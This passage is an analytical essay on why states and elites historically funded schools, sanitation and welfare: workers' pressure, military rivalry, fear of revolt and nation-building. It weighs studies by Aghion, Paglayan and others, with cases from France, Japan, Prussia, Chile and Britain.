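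Access to medical care depended more on pressure from workers than prevention did. Krieger (2023) concludes in the final version of *Elites and health infrastructure improvements in industrializing regimes* that elites improved access because of organized workers' movements, while prevention served their own interests. An employer who only wanted a steady workforce might therefore have paid for sewers long before a hospital.

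### Employers who provided for their own workers

Some employers paid for schools and clinics directly, but in industrial towns they seldom did so on a large scale. Britain's Factory Acts of 1802 and 1833 ordered some manufacturers to set up schools for the children they employed, but the government enforced the laws poorly and such schools remained uncommon. French industrialists financed schools of weaving, chemistry and design. From the 1830s, Dutch industrialists founded industrial schools that the state later helped to fund. Most of these schools taught skills the founders' industries could use. General education was worth less to any single firm, for the reason Kitson gave.

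A company that dominates a remote region has more to gain from paying for schools and clinics, because few local competitors can hire its workers away and it may have to attract workers from far away. The United Fruit Company, an American banana exporter, held a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. Méndez and Van Patten (2022) compared places just inside its boundary with similar places just outside. In 1973, households inside were 26 percent less likely to be poor. Company documents show that managers worried about attracting and keeping enough workers, and the company invested heavily in housing, schools and hospitals. Méndez and Van Patten think this investment probably explains the difference.

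Union Minière, the company that ran the copper mines of Katanga in the Belgian Congo, at first relied on men who came from far away on short contracts and then went home. Because labor ran short in the 1920s, the company began late in the decade to offer longer contracts and encouraged miners to bring their wives and children. It provided family housing and medical care, and missionaries ran schools for the children, some of whom would become the next generation of miners. When demand for copper collapsed in the early 1930s, the company laid off thousands of workers, and those who had to leave the camps lost their housing and medical care.

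### When labor is plentiful or useless

Employers lose much of their reason to provide for workers once they can easily replace them, even if they still need labor. An employer who can hire newcomers has less to lose when a worker dies or never learns to read. Galor and Moav's model leaves out migration, and they point out that European workers were leaving for America in this period, so European employers could not fill a shortage by bringing people in. British capitalists could, however, invest abroad, where their returns did not depend on the skills of workers at home.

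If employers no longer needed labor, they would also lose their reason to prevent disease among workers, because a cholera outbreak would not stop production. Industries that use water would still want waterworks, but a pipe that supplies a steel mill need not reach the surrounding houses. Support for extending it would have to come from people who wanted the water themselves or feared infection. Hospitals might lose less employer support, since in Prussia workers had to press for them anyway. But workers without jobs could no longer threaten to strike.

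Large landowners who no longer needed workers would have no reason to keep people uneducated. A planter whose machines picked all his cotton would not mind if local children went to school and left for the city, but he would still object to paying for the school.

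## Military rivalry and the spread of primary schooling

Some governments built primary schools before employers had much use for educated workers, at a time when they had just lost a war or feared another. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866, many Austrians blamed the defeat on their soldiers' poorer schooling, and in 1869 their parliament passed a new school law. A government that expects to fight with a mass army has a reason to educate ordinary children even if it never earns the money back in taxes.

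### What an army gains from schooled recruits

*Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2014) lists three things rulers might want from primary schools: basic skills in language and arithmetic, group discipline, and patriotism.

Literacy and a common language became more useful to armies as they grew. Officers can shout orders to a few hundred men in a field, but an army of hundreds of thousands, spread along a front and supplied by rail, needs written orders, maps and manuals, and corporals who can read them. Its soldiers also need to share a language. In 1863, 7.5 million French citizens, about a fifth of the population, spoke only local dialects.

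Schools also get children used to keeping fixed hours and obeying a stranger. Patriotism is useful to an army because officers cannot watch every conscript, and a man who does not care which side wins may hang back or desert.

Educating future soldiers takes as long as educating workers, so a government that expects an invasion next month will buy rifles instead. Governments have the strongest military reason to fund schooling when a threat is serious and likely to last.

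### France after Sedan

French politicians had plans to improve schools before the war with Prussia. Most schools were private and religious, and the teacher might be a priest or anyone else who could read. Victor Duruy, who became education minister in 1863, proposed sweeping reforms. His plan had too little support, especially among rural people influenced by the Church, and Emperor Napoleon III let the legislature defeat it.

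On September 2, 1870, the Prussians captured the emperor at Sedan, and the next year France lost Alsace and Lorraine. Conservatives saw the defeat as a punishment for abandoning France's traditions. Progressives blamed Prussia's better schools, and journalists called the Prussian schoolteacher the architect of Sedan. They may have been wrong about why Prussia won, but the belief was enough to strengthen the reformers. Enrollment and spending rose faster in the 1870s, with local taxes leading the way. Jules Ferry, who became education minister in 1879, then put through a series of national laws:

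- In 1881 he abolished fees in public elementary schools.
- In 1882 he made schooling compulsory from age six to thirteen.
- In 1883 he required a public school in every village with more than twenty school-age children.
- In 1885 he provided subsidies for school buildings and teachers' pay.
- In 1886 he set a common teaching program and arranged for the state to monitor it.

The government built 17,320 schools, enlarged 5,428 and repaired 8,381. Teachers told children from their first day that their first duty was to defend the fatherland. Dictation exercises taught children about military service and paying taxes as well as spelling, and gymnastics was supposed to prepare boys to be good soldiers.

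The laws probably changed what French children learned, and who paid for it, more than how many of them went to school. Primary enrollment rose from 1,176 pupils per 10,000 inhabitants in 1870 to 1,430 in 1912, but the 1870 figure was already higher than the average of 1,054 that Aghion and colleagues calculate for all the countries and years in their data. The defeat at Sedan sped up a change that was already under way. States across Europe had begun to take charge of schooling in the first half of the nineteenth century, according to EHNE's *State and School in Europe (Nineteenth–Twenty-first Century)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of European history.

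The defeat also ended the empire, and the republicans who replaced it had their own reasons to take schools away from the Church. They had also put down an uprising in Paris in 1871, and Paglayan considers such internal conflict the main trigger for mass schooling. The French case shows that politicians used the military argument and that it won support, but not that it would have been enough on its own.

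### Japan after Perry's warships

Japan's leaders had a weaker political foundation and faced a greater threat. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships and demanded that Japan open its ports to trade. The government signed a treaty in March 1854. Its later reforms did not satisfy the samurai, the warrior class, and in 1868 rebels overthrew the government in the name of the young Emperor Meiji.

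The new leaders studied Western countries closely. Kido Koin, one of the most senior, concluded that the West owed its economic and military power to mass schooling and mass conscription. In 1872 the government announced four years of compulsory schooling for all children. Employers' demand for educated workers is unlikely to have been the reason, because more than 80 percent of workers were still in farming, fishing and mining, according to Japan's education ministry.

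Japan's leaders had motives besides foreign danger. The historian Brian Platt writes in Children and Youth in History's *Educational Reform in Japan (19th c.)* that they also hoped schools would curb mounting disorder at home. The preamble to the 1872 law, reproduced on the same site, recommends learning as the way to succeed in life and mentions military affairs only as one use among many. But the preamble addressed parents, whom the government had to persuade to send their children and, unless they were poor, to pay tuition.

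In the 1870s, angry taxpayers rioted against compulsory schooling, as they had against the draft. They destroyed at least 2,000 schools, nearly a tenth of the total, usually by burning them. Far more families kept their children at home. The table shows the share of primary-age children enrolled, from Children and Youth in History's *Meiji Era School Attendence [Tables]*.

| Year | Boys | Girls | All |
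|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 39.9% | 15.1% | 28.1% |
| 1880 | 58.7% | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| 1890 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 48.9% |
| 1900 | 90.4% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| 1905 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 95.6% |

By 1910 the total had reached 98.1 percent, according to Aghion and colleagues. The early figures overstate how much schooling children received. MEXT's *The Establishment of Elementary Schools and Attendance* reports that about 65 percent of pupils in 1875 were in the first semester of the lowest grade, and that some 40 percent of school buildings were rented from Buddhist temples. Many schools hardly differed from those from before the law. In July 1883, when families needed help in the fields, an average of 54 of the 119 children enrolled at one village school came each day.

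Fear of the West better explains why the government passed the law than why the classrooms eventually filled. Enrollment stalled in the late 1880s and rose most steeply between 1890 and 1905, about forty years after Perry's arrival. Japan fought China and Russia in those years, but it was also industrializing. Girls' enrollment rose sixfold, although the army did not draft girls. The government may have wanted mothers who would raise loyal sons, but that is a much less direct military reason than needing soldiers who could read.

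Aghion and colleagues believe that schooling helped Japan win both wars. It may have, but a soldier aged 20 in 1895 would have reached school age around 1881, when about four in ten boys were not even enrolled.

### A comparison of 137 countries

France and Japan could be exceptions, so Aghion and colleagues assembled yearly data on 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. The European records go back to the nineteenth century, while those for the wider set of countries mostly begin after the Second World War. They measured schooling as primary pupils per 10,000 inhabitants.

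To measure military threats, Aghion and colleagues used a list of rivalries that the political scientist William Thompson had compiled from histories of foreign policy. Two countries count as rivals if their leaders regarded each other as competitors, enemies and sources of threats that might become military. This measure includes threats that never led to fighting. Countries had at least one rival in about half of the observations, but they had fought a war in the previous ten years in only 24 percent of those. Aghion and colleagues left out years in which a country was at war, when records are unreliable and money is short.

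The analysis uses fixed effects, which compare each country with its own average and remove any change that all countries shared in a given year. It therefore tests whether a country's enrollment was unusually high, for that country and that year, when it had a rival.

Primary school enrollment was slightly higher in countries with a military rival, by about 55 pupils per 10,000 inhabitants. That is a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 5 percent of average enrollment. For comparison, French enrollment rose by 254 pupils per 10,000 between 1870 and 1912. Countries that had fought a war in the previous ten years had 102 more pupils per 10,000 than those that had not.

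Democracies had lower enrollment than autocracies facing similar threats. On a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), each extra point was associated with about 7 fewer pupils per 10,000. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this may be because elected leaders have shorter time horizons. The result is fragile, since the figure became slightly positive when they allowed each country its own steady trend. Paglayan, using different methods, found that democratization had little or no effect on primary enrollment on average, because most children in most countries already had access to school by then.

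Democracies did respond more strongly to threats. When Aghion and colleagues let the effect of rivalry vary with the type of government, they estimated

extra pupils per 10,000 with a rival = 94.1 + 22.3 × democracy score

The estimate is 317 extra pupils for the most democratic countries, 94 extra for those in the middle of the scale, and 129 fewer for the most autocratic. When each country is allowed its own trend, the estimate is positive at both ends of the scale, so the negative figure is not strong evidence that threats make dictators close schools. The evidence that threats make them open schools is also thin, since Aghion and colleagues found no clear relationship between rivalry and enrollment in countries whose leaders faced few constraints on their power.

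They explain the difference with a model in which a country can win a war only if both the ruling group and everyone else fight hard. Schooling makes fighting easier for each person. But if the rulers keep most of what the country produces, other people have little to defend and make less effort, so educating them adds less to the army's strength. Constraints on the rulers guarantee everyone else a large enough share to give them a reason to fight.

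The model implies that military threats should increase road building equally in democracies and autocracies, since roads are useful to an army whatever its soldiers think of their government. In data on 97 countries from 1960 to 2000, the length of paved roads grew nearly 2 percentage points a year faster in countries with a military rival, and the type of government made no detectable difference.

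Countries with more children in school also won more of their wars. Among countries that went to war within the next ten years, having 100 more pupils per 10,000 was associated with roughly one-third higher odds of winning, and somewhat more after adjusting for the size of both armies. Military spending did not predict victory. This fits the idea that schools strengthen armies, but richer countries tend to have both more pupils and better weapons, and the comparison did not account for income. It also counts a single war up to ten times, once for each year before it. Most of the pupils were too young to fight in the war that followed, so enrollment is relevant only as a sign of how many soldiers had gone to school earlier.

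### Whether rivalry caused the schooling

A nationalist government might both pick quarrels abroad and build schools to teach loyalty, in which case neither would have caused the other. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked for threats that a country had not brought on itself. For example, country A may border B, which has a rival, C, that does not border A. If A has no quarrel with either, their rivalry makes A's region more dangerous even though A did nothing to cause it.

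Countries in A's position had about 110 more pupils per 10,000 than would otherwise be expected. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to have a rival of their own. If the neighbors' quarrel affects A's schools only by giving A a rival, dividing the first number by the second gives the effect of having one, about 840 pupils per 10,000. (The exact estimate is 837.)

That is fifteen times the original figure and would raise average enrollment by almost 80 percent. Aghion and colleagues think the original was too low because rivalry is hard to measure. The gap could also arise because neighbors' quarrels affect schools in other ways, such as by reducing trade or spreading nationalism, both of which they acknowledge. The division multiplies any such effect nearly eightfold.

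These estimates leave out Western Europe and the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1990, when the superpowers' alliances largely determined which countries were rivals. When the web appendix to *Education and Military Rivalry* includes those countries, neighbors' rivalries predict a country's own so poorly that the usual test statistic falls to 4.9, below the most lenient threshold Aghion and colleagues cite, 6.7. The estimated effect becomes 5,115 primary school pupils per 10,000 inhabitants, or more than half the population, while the highest enrollment in the data is 3,023 per 10,000.

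| Method | Extra pupils per 10,000 with a rival | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Country and year fixed effects | 55 | 20 |
| Adding a separate trend for each country | 95 | 25 |
| Separate country averages before and after 1950 | 8 | 34 |
| Neighbors' rivalries, without Cold War Europe | 837 | 221 |
| Neighbors' rivalries, all countries | 5,115 | 2,313 |

In this test, democracies still show a stronger response, but the effect for a country in the middle of the democracy scale, shown in the third row, nearly disappears. Some of the original association may therefore reflect lasting differences between the periods before and after 1950. Aghion and colleagues write that their main results hold up, but the weaker effect in the third row deserves more attention than they give it.

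The standard errors are probably too small as well. They are calculated as if each year in each country were largely separate evidence, but French enrollment in 1886 was almost certain to be close to enrollment in 1885. Researchers usually allow for this by clustering, which groups all of a country's years together. Aghion and colleagues report in a footnote that most of their results lose statistical significance with clustering.

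The study's claims became more cautious over time. The first version, *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Persson and Rouzet, 2012), also used commodity prices to isolate the effect of rivalry, a method that the later abstracts do not mention. The 2014 draft concluded that investments in education "increase in response to military threats". The published version, *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019), stated that such investments "are associated with" military threats. The evidence supports the later wording. France and Japan were probably not the only countries where military rivalry encouraged schooling, but the evidence does not establish how much it increased schooling in the average country.

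### Skill or patriotism

Enrollment figures also don't show what the government wanted pupils to learn. A threatened state would have enrolled more children whether it wanted riflemen who could read a manual or men willing to die for their country. Aghion and colleagues say they cannot separate these aims with their data.

They do offer an indirect argument for skill. Rulers had rivals for centuries before 1800 and presumably valued brave, disciplined soldiers, yet they did not build mass school systems. That changed when industrial weapons and more complex strategy made educated soldiers more valuable. In the data, rivalry is associated with a larger increase in enrollment in industrial countries. For a country in the middle of the democracy scale, the effect becomes positive only once industry reaches roughly 20 to 25 percent of output.

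This argument is weaker than it looks. Industrial countries could also better afford schools, whatever they taught in them. Patriotism may also have become more useful to states, since earlier rulers often hired their soldiers and did not need the whole population's loyalty. In France, the new programs taught arithmetic and French along with the duty to fight, which suggests that the state wanted both skills and patriotism. A state can have good military reasons to teach children to read without having any to teach them much else.

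### Armies that need few soldiers, or only skilled ones

*Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2017) links the change from hired soldiers to conscripts with the growth of public provision. In their model, a ruler with a small army can pay it to fight. As the army grows, paying everyone enough to fight hard becomes too expensive, so the elite provides public goods that give the population something to defend. By the same reasoning, the elite would have less reason to provide those goods if armies shrank, as many have since the Cold War.

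A state that drafts every young man gets about one soldier for every two children it sends to school. If it recruits only one young person in a hundred, it schools a hundred children for each soldier. It would be cheaper to choose recruits who can already read, or to teach recruits to read after they enlist. Military need alone would then no longer justify a school in every village.

A state whose military relied on a few thousand engineers and pilots would still need advanced education, but only for a few people. It might pay for technical colleges and selective secondary schools while neglecting other schools. Its one remaining reason to school children widely would be that nobody can pick out the best future engineers at the age of six. That would justify a few years of basic teaching followed by an examination, but not further schooling for those who fail.

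Patriotic teaching could outlast the need for soldiers if a government still wanted civilians to put up with bombing, shortages or high taxes during a war. If machines did the fighting and resource rents paid for them, civilians would matter less to the outcome, though a government might still fear that they would side with the enemy.

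## Schooling to teach obedience and national loyalty

A government that needs neither workers nor soldiers may still fear its own people. Paglayan argues that this fear did more than industry or foreign wars to lead European and Latin American states to build primary schools. Their rulers wanted children to grow up to accept the existing order, whether or not the children's future work would be worth anything to the state.

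### Why frightened elites turned to schools

In Paglayan's theory, rulers can prevent revolts by using force, making concessions, or teaching people from childhood to obey. Schools are expensive and take years to have any effect, so in peaceful times most politicians see no need for them, even when reformers recommend them. After a violent mass uprising, the same politicians may decide that the population is more dangerous, and force less reliable, than they had thought. Concessions do not solve the problem either, because people who have won one can demand another.

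In the early 1830s, after a bad harvest, French workers and peasants turned against the government they had helped bring to power in the revolution of 1830, destroying granaries and tax offices. Paglayan told Evans in *Raised to Obey*, an interview about her book, that the government sent the National Guard, but guardsmen often joined the protesters. François Guizot, who had been interior minister, then drafted the law of 1833 that required towns to maintain a primary school. He argued that men who learned as children to respect the sovereign and the laws were "a guarantee of rest and order". France was at peace with its neighbors when the law passed. Enrollment grew from 32 percent in 1832 to 71 percent by 1848, partly in private and religious schools.

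Reformers expected schools to produce obedience in three ways. Lessons praising moderation and self-sacrifice would make poor children content with their lot. Rewards and punishments would teach them that obeying was in their own interest, so teachers praised children who sat quietly and punished those who lied, quarreled or spoke out of turn. Daily attendance, fixed timetables and silent marches from classroom to playground would make obedience a habit.

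Prussian schools taught obedience explicitly. In a 1768 teachers' manual quoted by Kling, the reformer Johann Felbiger had every pupil memorize that "to resist authority is to rebel against the divine order". The Cato Institute's *Raised to Obey*, a review of Paglayan's book, quotes a 1757 Silesian economic journal that gave the aim of schooling as "inner contentment".

Teaching the poor to read was also a risk, because they might read radical pamphlets. Continental European governments thought they could control this risk by choosing the textbooks, training the teachers and sending inspectors. They cared more about a teacher's morals than his learning. Latin American governments hired large numbers of women, whom officials considered docile and could pay very little. English politicians were less confident that the state could control what people read, and Paglayan thinks this partly explains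 why England built schools so late.

The theory applies to a frightened government only if the state can afford schools and its leaders already know of the idea that schools can teach obedience. The leaders must also expect to stay in power long enough to benefit.

### Enrollment after civil wars

Paglayan tested the theory on 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015, looking at civil wars in which the state was one of the sides. The test was demanding because most earlier research suggested that civil wars would reduce schooling or leave it unchanged. Twenty-three of the countries had fought such a war and had enrollment records from before it, and she used the earliest such war in each.

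Twelve of the wars took place under governments that stayed undemocratic throughout. In those countries, primary enrollment averaged 20 percent of children aged 5 to 14 just before the war and 32 percent twenty years after it. Paglayan compares these countries with others that had no civil war and estimates that the wars raised enrollment by 11.2 percentage points, nearly the whole increase. Enrollment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the fighting. Banking crises had no comparable effect, so it seems that not every kind of national crisis leads to more schooling.

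She measures the increase from the year before each war, so it can't consist only of children going back to school when the fighting stopped. She objects to the evidence on wars between states because, as she told Evans, enrollment in Western countries only recovered what it had lost after such wars.

Twelve countries are a small sample, however, and civil wars often coincide with other political and economic changes that could affect schools. Paglayan acknowledges that she cannot rule out these other explanations. Enrollment also depends on whether parents send their children to school.

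Chile's school reform after the civil war of 1859 gives better evidence of the motive. An earlier civil war, in 1851, was a dispute among conservative elites with little popular involvement, and no national school law followed. In 1859 the rebels had mass support and at first outnumbered government troops four to one. The government began to carry out a new school law in 1863, and enrollment rose from 12.3 to 19 percent over the next decade. One of the children's textbooks the government distributed included the line, "if you are a subject, you must obey and behave well".

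Paglayan estimates that Atacama, where the revolt began, would have had 26 percent fewer schools if it had not rebelled. Four provinces where the army had quickly put down the rebellion gained few more schools than provinces that had stayed loyal. This fits her claim that governments turn to schools where force has worked badly, but the comparison depends on a single province. The government was probably not responding to demand from Atacama's parents, because its school inspectors repeatedly reported that parents were indifferent to education.

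### What the dates show about Prussia

Frederick II issued his decree on village schools in August 1763, a few months after the Seven Years' War ended. The timing suggests a military motive, and Tanaka's Japanese study of the decree's origins, *「一般地方学事通則」の成立過程と性格* (1959), supports this. The army had run short of noncommissioned officers during the war because few soldiers could write. Tanaka also identifies an economic motive. While campaigning in Saxony, Frederick had seen that village schools helped the silk industry, which he wanted to promote at home.

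Johann Hecker, who drafted the decree, based it on an ordinance for Ravensberg, in the west of the kingdom, dated April 6, 1754. The war began in 1756, so a wartime shortage of sergeants cannot have inspired the original plan. Paglayan, following the historian James Melton, traces Frederick's interest in schools to peasant revolts in the 1740s and 1750s. Landlords had demanded more days of unpaid work, and estates were changing hands so often that many peasants felt no loyalty to the new owners. Frederick reduced the labor obligations by decree, but his advisers warned that the peasants might then ask for more.

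The revolts came early enough to explain the plan of 1754, but not why Frederick waited until 1763 to extend it to the whole countryside. The war could explain the timing. He may have taken a plan for keeping peasants quiet and applied it more widely once he also wanted sergeants and silk production.

The curriculum fits the first purpose better. Schools taught religion and morals first, then reading, then writing, and many children left before they learned to write. Arithmetic was not compulsory. A king who mainly wanted sergeants who could write would have had reason to teach writing sooner.

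### Loyalty to a nation

A state can teach obedience without imposing a common language or identity. Prussia taught Polish-speaking children in Polish and let Catholic districts remain Catholic. Paglayan found that only about half of the first primary school laws in European and Latin American countries required teaching in a common language. Nation-building, the attempt to give a population a shared language, identity or set of civic values, was therefore a separate aim that only some governments had. In *The Historical Political Economy of Education* (2022), a survey of the field, Paglayan finds more support for explanations based on these two aims than for those based on industry or democracy, though one of the theories she was judging was her own.

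Alesina, Giuliano and Reich (2021), in *Nation-Building and Education*, model how dictatorships and democracies choose whether to make their populations more alike. In their model, the incentive to do so is strongest under the threat of democratization, because a ruler who may soon have to accept the majority's decisions gains if the majority has come to share his outlook by then.

Voters can have the same aim. By the middle of the nineteenth century, more than half of American children aged 5 to 14 were already in school, yet states began to make schooling compulsory. Bandiera, Mohnen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Nation-Building Through Compulsory Schooling During the Age of Mass Migration* that American-born voters wanted to teach civic values to immigrants' children. They could not measure immigrants' values directly, so they assumed that people from countries without compulsory state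 schooling were less likely to have learned such values.

States with more immigrants from countries without compulsory schooling passed compulsory schooling laws earlier. A one-standard-deviation increase in these immigrants' share of the population roughly doubled a state's chance of passing a law in a given decade. Immigrants from countries with compulsory schooling had no such effect, so the result isn't due to immigration in general. It also held when Bandiera and colleagues accounted for immigrants' literacy, religion, command of English and children's school attendance. County records from 1890 suggest that the same groups had been less willing to use American public schools before the laws required it.

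Bandiera and colleagues' measure could still capture something other than civic values, such as voters' dislike of particular nationalities. They also found some support for economic motives, including employers' need for skills. But a need for labor alone would not explain why the immigrants' countries of origin mattered so much.

### Voters and reformers who wanted schools

The United States is hard to fit to a theory that elites impose schools on the masses. The historian Jonathan Zimmerman, in a largely admiring review of Paglayan's book (*The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, Education Next, 2025), points out that almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools took off. The country never adopted a national curriculum. Its civil war did not set off the kind of school building that Paglayan found elsewhere, although newly enfranchised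 Black Southerners pressed their states to set up schools. After most of them lost the vote, philanthropists replaced state officials as the main builders of schools in the South.

Paglayan told Girardot in *Mass Education Was Designed to Quash Critical Thinking* that Massachusetts passed its first education law after Shays' Rebellion, an armed revolt of the 1780s. Fear of disorder may well have persuaded some legislators to support schooling. But poor and Black Americans also wanted schools because they hoped to improve their lives, and where they could vote, politicians had a reason to build schools even if they did not fear unrest.

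Politicians may also have come to see schools as a solution to more and more problems. In 1850 the British prime minister, Lord John Russell, argued that compulsory state schooling would be immoral and un-British. By the 1880s, members of Parliament routinely linked schools to social mobility, child welfare, emigration and the civil service. *Visions of deliverance* (Smith, 2023) analyzes about 1.1 million parliamentary speeches from 1804 to 1913 and attributes the change to the spread of the social sciences, whose theories made schooling central to social progress. The pattern held when the analysis accounted for economic, political and social development.

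Smith's evidence covers what politicians said about schools, but a theory can be popular for years before anyone pays to act on it. Chile's Congress did not act on such ideas until after the revolt. Politicians probably got their views of what schools could do from these ideas, but fear, votes or money determined when they built schools.

### Whether the lessons work

A ruler deciding whether to keep paying for schools would want to know whether lessons in obedience and national loyalty work. Some of the best evidence comes from a textbook reform in China.

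Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new high school politics course that the government had designed to influence students' beliefs. Each province began with a single entering class, so students in the same province who started high school a year apart could study entirely different textbooks. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates and compared those who had used the old textbooks with those who had used the new ones, allowing for differences between provinces and between year groups.

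| Subject | Students who had used the new textbooks |
|---|---|
| Government officials | Trusted them more and thought bribery less common |
| Democracy | Saw China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestrained democracy |
| Free markets | Were more skeptical |
| National identity | Moved slightly as the government wished, but not significantly |
| Environmental protection | Moved slightly against the government's wishes, but not significantly |
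| Political activity | No significant difference |
| Stocks and bonds | Invested less |

The statistically significant changes in political and economic views were small, around 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation. For the median question, the new textbooks persuaded 8 percent of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred view. If 50 students in 100 would otherwise have disagreed with the government, the textbooks persuaded about four of them.

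Many students admitted to little trust in the police or local government, which suggests they weren't just giving the answers they thought were safe. The new books had no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general, so they seem to have changed opinions of the government in particular.

It is much less certain that such changes make a revolt less likely. In a separate survey of a broader population, Cantoni and colleagues found that people who trusted local officials more were less likely to join demonstrations or refuse to pay taxes, but this is only a correlation. The students in their main study attended one of China's best universities and had been in school for nine years before they used either textbook. The study therefore measures the added effect of a new course, and provides little evidence about the effect of a first school on a village that has just rebelled.

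Schools can also teach the opposite of what the government wants. Matus, in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025), criticizes Paglayan for treating teachers as mere functionaries and leaving out what parents and pupils did. He notes that Czech-language schools under the Austro-Hungarian Empire helped revive Czech culture, and that Romanian teachers resisted their education minister's reforms. Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that attempts to assimilate German Americans in the early twentieth century backfired.

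Argentina's schools probably backfired too. The liberals who passed the 1884 school law believed that people who could reason abstractly would see for themselves that rebellion was wrong, so the curriculum included physics, chemistry and geometry. According to Paglayan, this helped create an educated middle class that later formed its own party and turned against the oligarchy.

### Schooling for people whose work has no value

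Fear of revolt would still be a reason to fund schools if states no longer needed their citizens' labor. That fear might grow, since a government could see large numbers of people without work or prospects as more dangerous than people with jobs to lose.

But such a government would have little reason to teach much. Frederick's village schools did not require arithmetic, and a ruler who remembered Argentina might leave out the sciences too. A few years of moral lessons and simple reading would be enough, taught by people the state chose for their loyalty. Enrollment might hardly change, since governments already keep schools open when many children learn little in them. Paglayan told Girardot that roughly a third of the world's children cannot read a simple sentence after four years of school.

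Even this limited provision would depend on schools being a good way to prevent revolts. The Chinese government changed the textbooks of students who were going to high school anyway, so any loyalty it gained cost very little. If loyalty were the only benefit, it would have to justify the cost of the buildings and teachers as well. Broadcasting might produce loyalty for less money. Cantoni and colleagues compare their own figure of 8 percent with an estimate that Fox News, an American television channel, persuaded 3 to 8 percent of viewers who did not already agree with it. Schools reach children earlier and for far more hours, but they cost far more than a television channel.

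Better means of repression would further weaken the motive for teaching obedience. Guizot turned to schools after guardsmen sided with the crowds they were supposed to control. A government that could detect a conspiracy before it spread, or whose forces would never change sides, would have less reason to spend years teaching every child to obey.

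## War, the fitness of recruits and the growth of welfare

An army can teach recruits to read, but it can do little about growth stunted by hunger or factory work in childhood. A state that expects to raise a mass army therefore has a military reason to protect children's health as well as educate them. Obinger (2020), in *Conscription, the Military, and Welfare State Development*, describes two further motives, the need for people's loyalty during a war and the pressure afterwards to compensate those who fought.

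### Recruits who failed the medical

Conscription gave governments a regular count of how many young men were in poor health. Austria-Hungary adopted it in 1868 and France in 1873, each after losing a war to Prussia, which had drafted its young men since 1814. Army doctors found so many recruits unfit that generals and politicians were alarmed.

| Men examined | Date | Share found unfit |
|---|---|---|
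| German Empire | 1870s | 54% |
| Switzerland | 1878 | 51% |
| British industrial cities such as York, Leeds and Sheffield | 1897–1901 | nearly half |
| Austria-Hungary (first examination) | 1912 | 70% |
| Japan | 1935 | 40% |

These rates are a poor way to compare the health of different countries, because armies had different standards and counted rejections differently. *The Military Origins of Labor Protection Legislation in Imperial Germany* (Dörr, Grawe and Obinger, 2020) cites two rejection rates for Prussia in the 1830s, one of 6 to 9 percent and another of about 37 percent, which seems to include men who were only temporarily unfit. An army that needs few men can also be more selective.

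### Prussia's child labor law

Prussia's restrictions on child labor are the best-known case of an army protecting children, but also one of the weakest. In 1828 Lieutenant General Heinrich Wilhelm von Horn reported to the king that industrial districts could not supply their full share of soldiers, and that factory owners were making children work at night. The king told his ministers to find a remedy. In 1839 Prussia banned children under nine from factories and mines and limited those under 16 to ten hours a day, with no night shifts.

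Dörr and colleagues consider the influence of Horn's report "greatly exaggerated". The report is lost. The interior minister, who sided with business, stalled for years and blamed the recruits' poor condition on schools that made boys study too many ancient languages. The governor of the Rhine Province initiated a bill only ten years later, and the army did not comment on it. A military orphanage in Potsdam even took part in child labor.

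The army wasn't short of men either. Until at least 1864 it drafted fewer recruits than its doctors passed as fit, so it could fill its ranks without making anyone healthier. The law seems to have made little difference to recruits' health, since the broader measure of unfitness was 37.2 percent in 1831 and 37.6 percent in 1854.

Military arguments became more common later in the century. Joachim Heer, the main architect of Switzerland's Factory Act of 1877, argued that its ban on child labor would keep the country able to defend itself. *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century* (Starke 2018) reports that military leaders' worries about recruits inspired early laws on labor protection and social insurance in Austria. *Social War Preparation* found moderate support for social reform in the Habsburg military press from 1870 to 1914, but the reasons given largely overlapped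 with those of politicians, so it is hard to tell how much influence the army itself had.

Germany had one of Europe's strongest armies and failed more than half of the young men it examined, yet its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, refused to extend protection at work. The rules for young workers did not change between 1853 and 1891, the year after he left office (Ayaß 2002, *Bismarck und der Arbeiterschutz*). In 1909 Karl Trimborn, a member of the Catholic Centre Party, told parliament that nobody had a greater interest in protecting workers than the minister of war, and colleagues called out their agreement. But a politician who wanted shorter hours for other reasons would also have found this argument useful. Dörr and colleagues conclude that military arguments gained weight over time but were never the main motive for German labor protection before the First World War.

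### From the Boer War to school meals

Britain had no conscription before 1916, and its volunteer army performed badly against the Boer republics of South Africa between 1899 and 1902. General Sir Frederick Maurice claimed that of every five men who tried to enlist, only two were still effective soldiers two years later. In 1903 the army's chief medical officer, Sir William Taylor, reported that doctors had rejected 234,914 (34.6 percent) of the 679,703 men they examined between 1893 and 1902. In January 1904 The Spectator (1904) described public unease about the "physical deterioration of our race".

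The government had by then appointed a committee to investigate. In Hansard's *Committee on Physical Deterioration*, a minister told the Commons that the committee's original instructions concerned the large share of recruits whom the army rejected for physical causes. The committee reported in July 1904. Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals in 1906 and required them to inspect pupils' health in 1907. The committee's evidence only partly supports the view that Britain fed its schoolchildren because it needed better soldiers.

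In the *Fitzroy Report* (1904), the Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration rejected the army's figures as a guide to the nation's health. Only the poorest men tried to enlist when jobs were plentiful, so the rejection rate depended on the labor market. It also depended on the rules, which had recently become stricter about teeth. Of 90 Glasgow factory workers who applied to the army or navy, 85 passed. The committee compared judging the people's health by failed recruits to judging their morals by criminals. Taylor himself denied having shown that the population was getting weaker, though he found the number of unfit men disturbing enough to deserve an inquiry.

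When the committee turned to school meals, the main argument was about education. The law compelled children to attend school, and witnesses called it cruel and wasteful to make a starving child sit through lessons. Nearly all agreed that someone should feed these children, but they disagreed about how many there were. Alfred Eichholz, a school inspector, put the number in London at 122,000, or 16 percent of elementary pupils, while the London School Board thought no more than 10,000 were malnourished.

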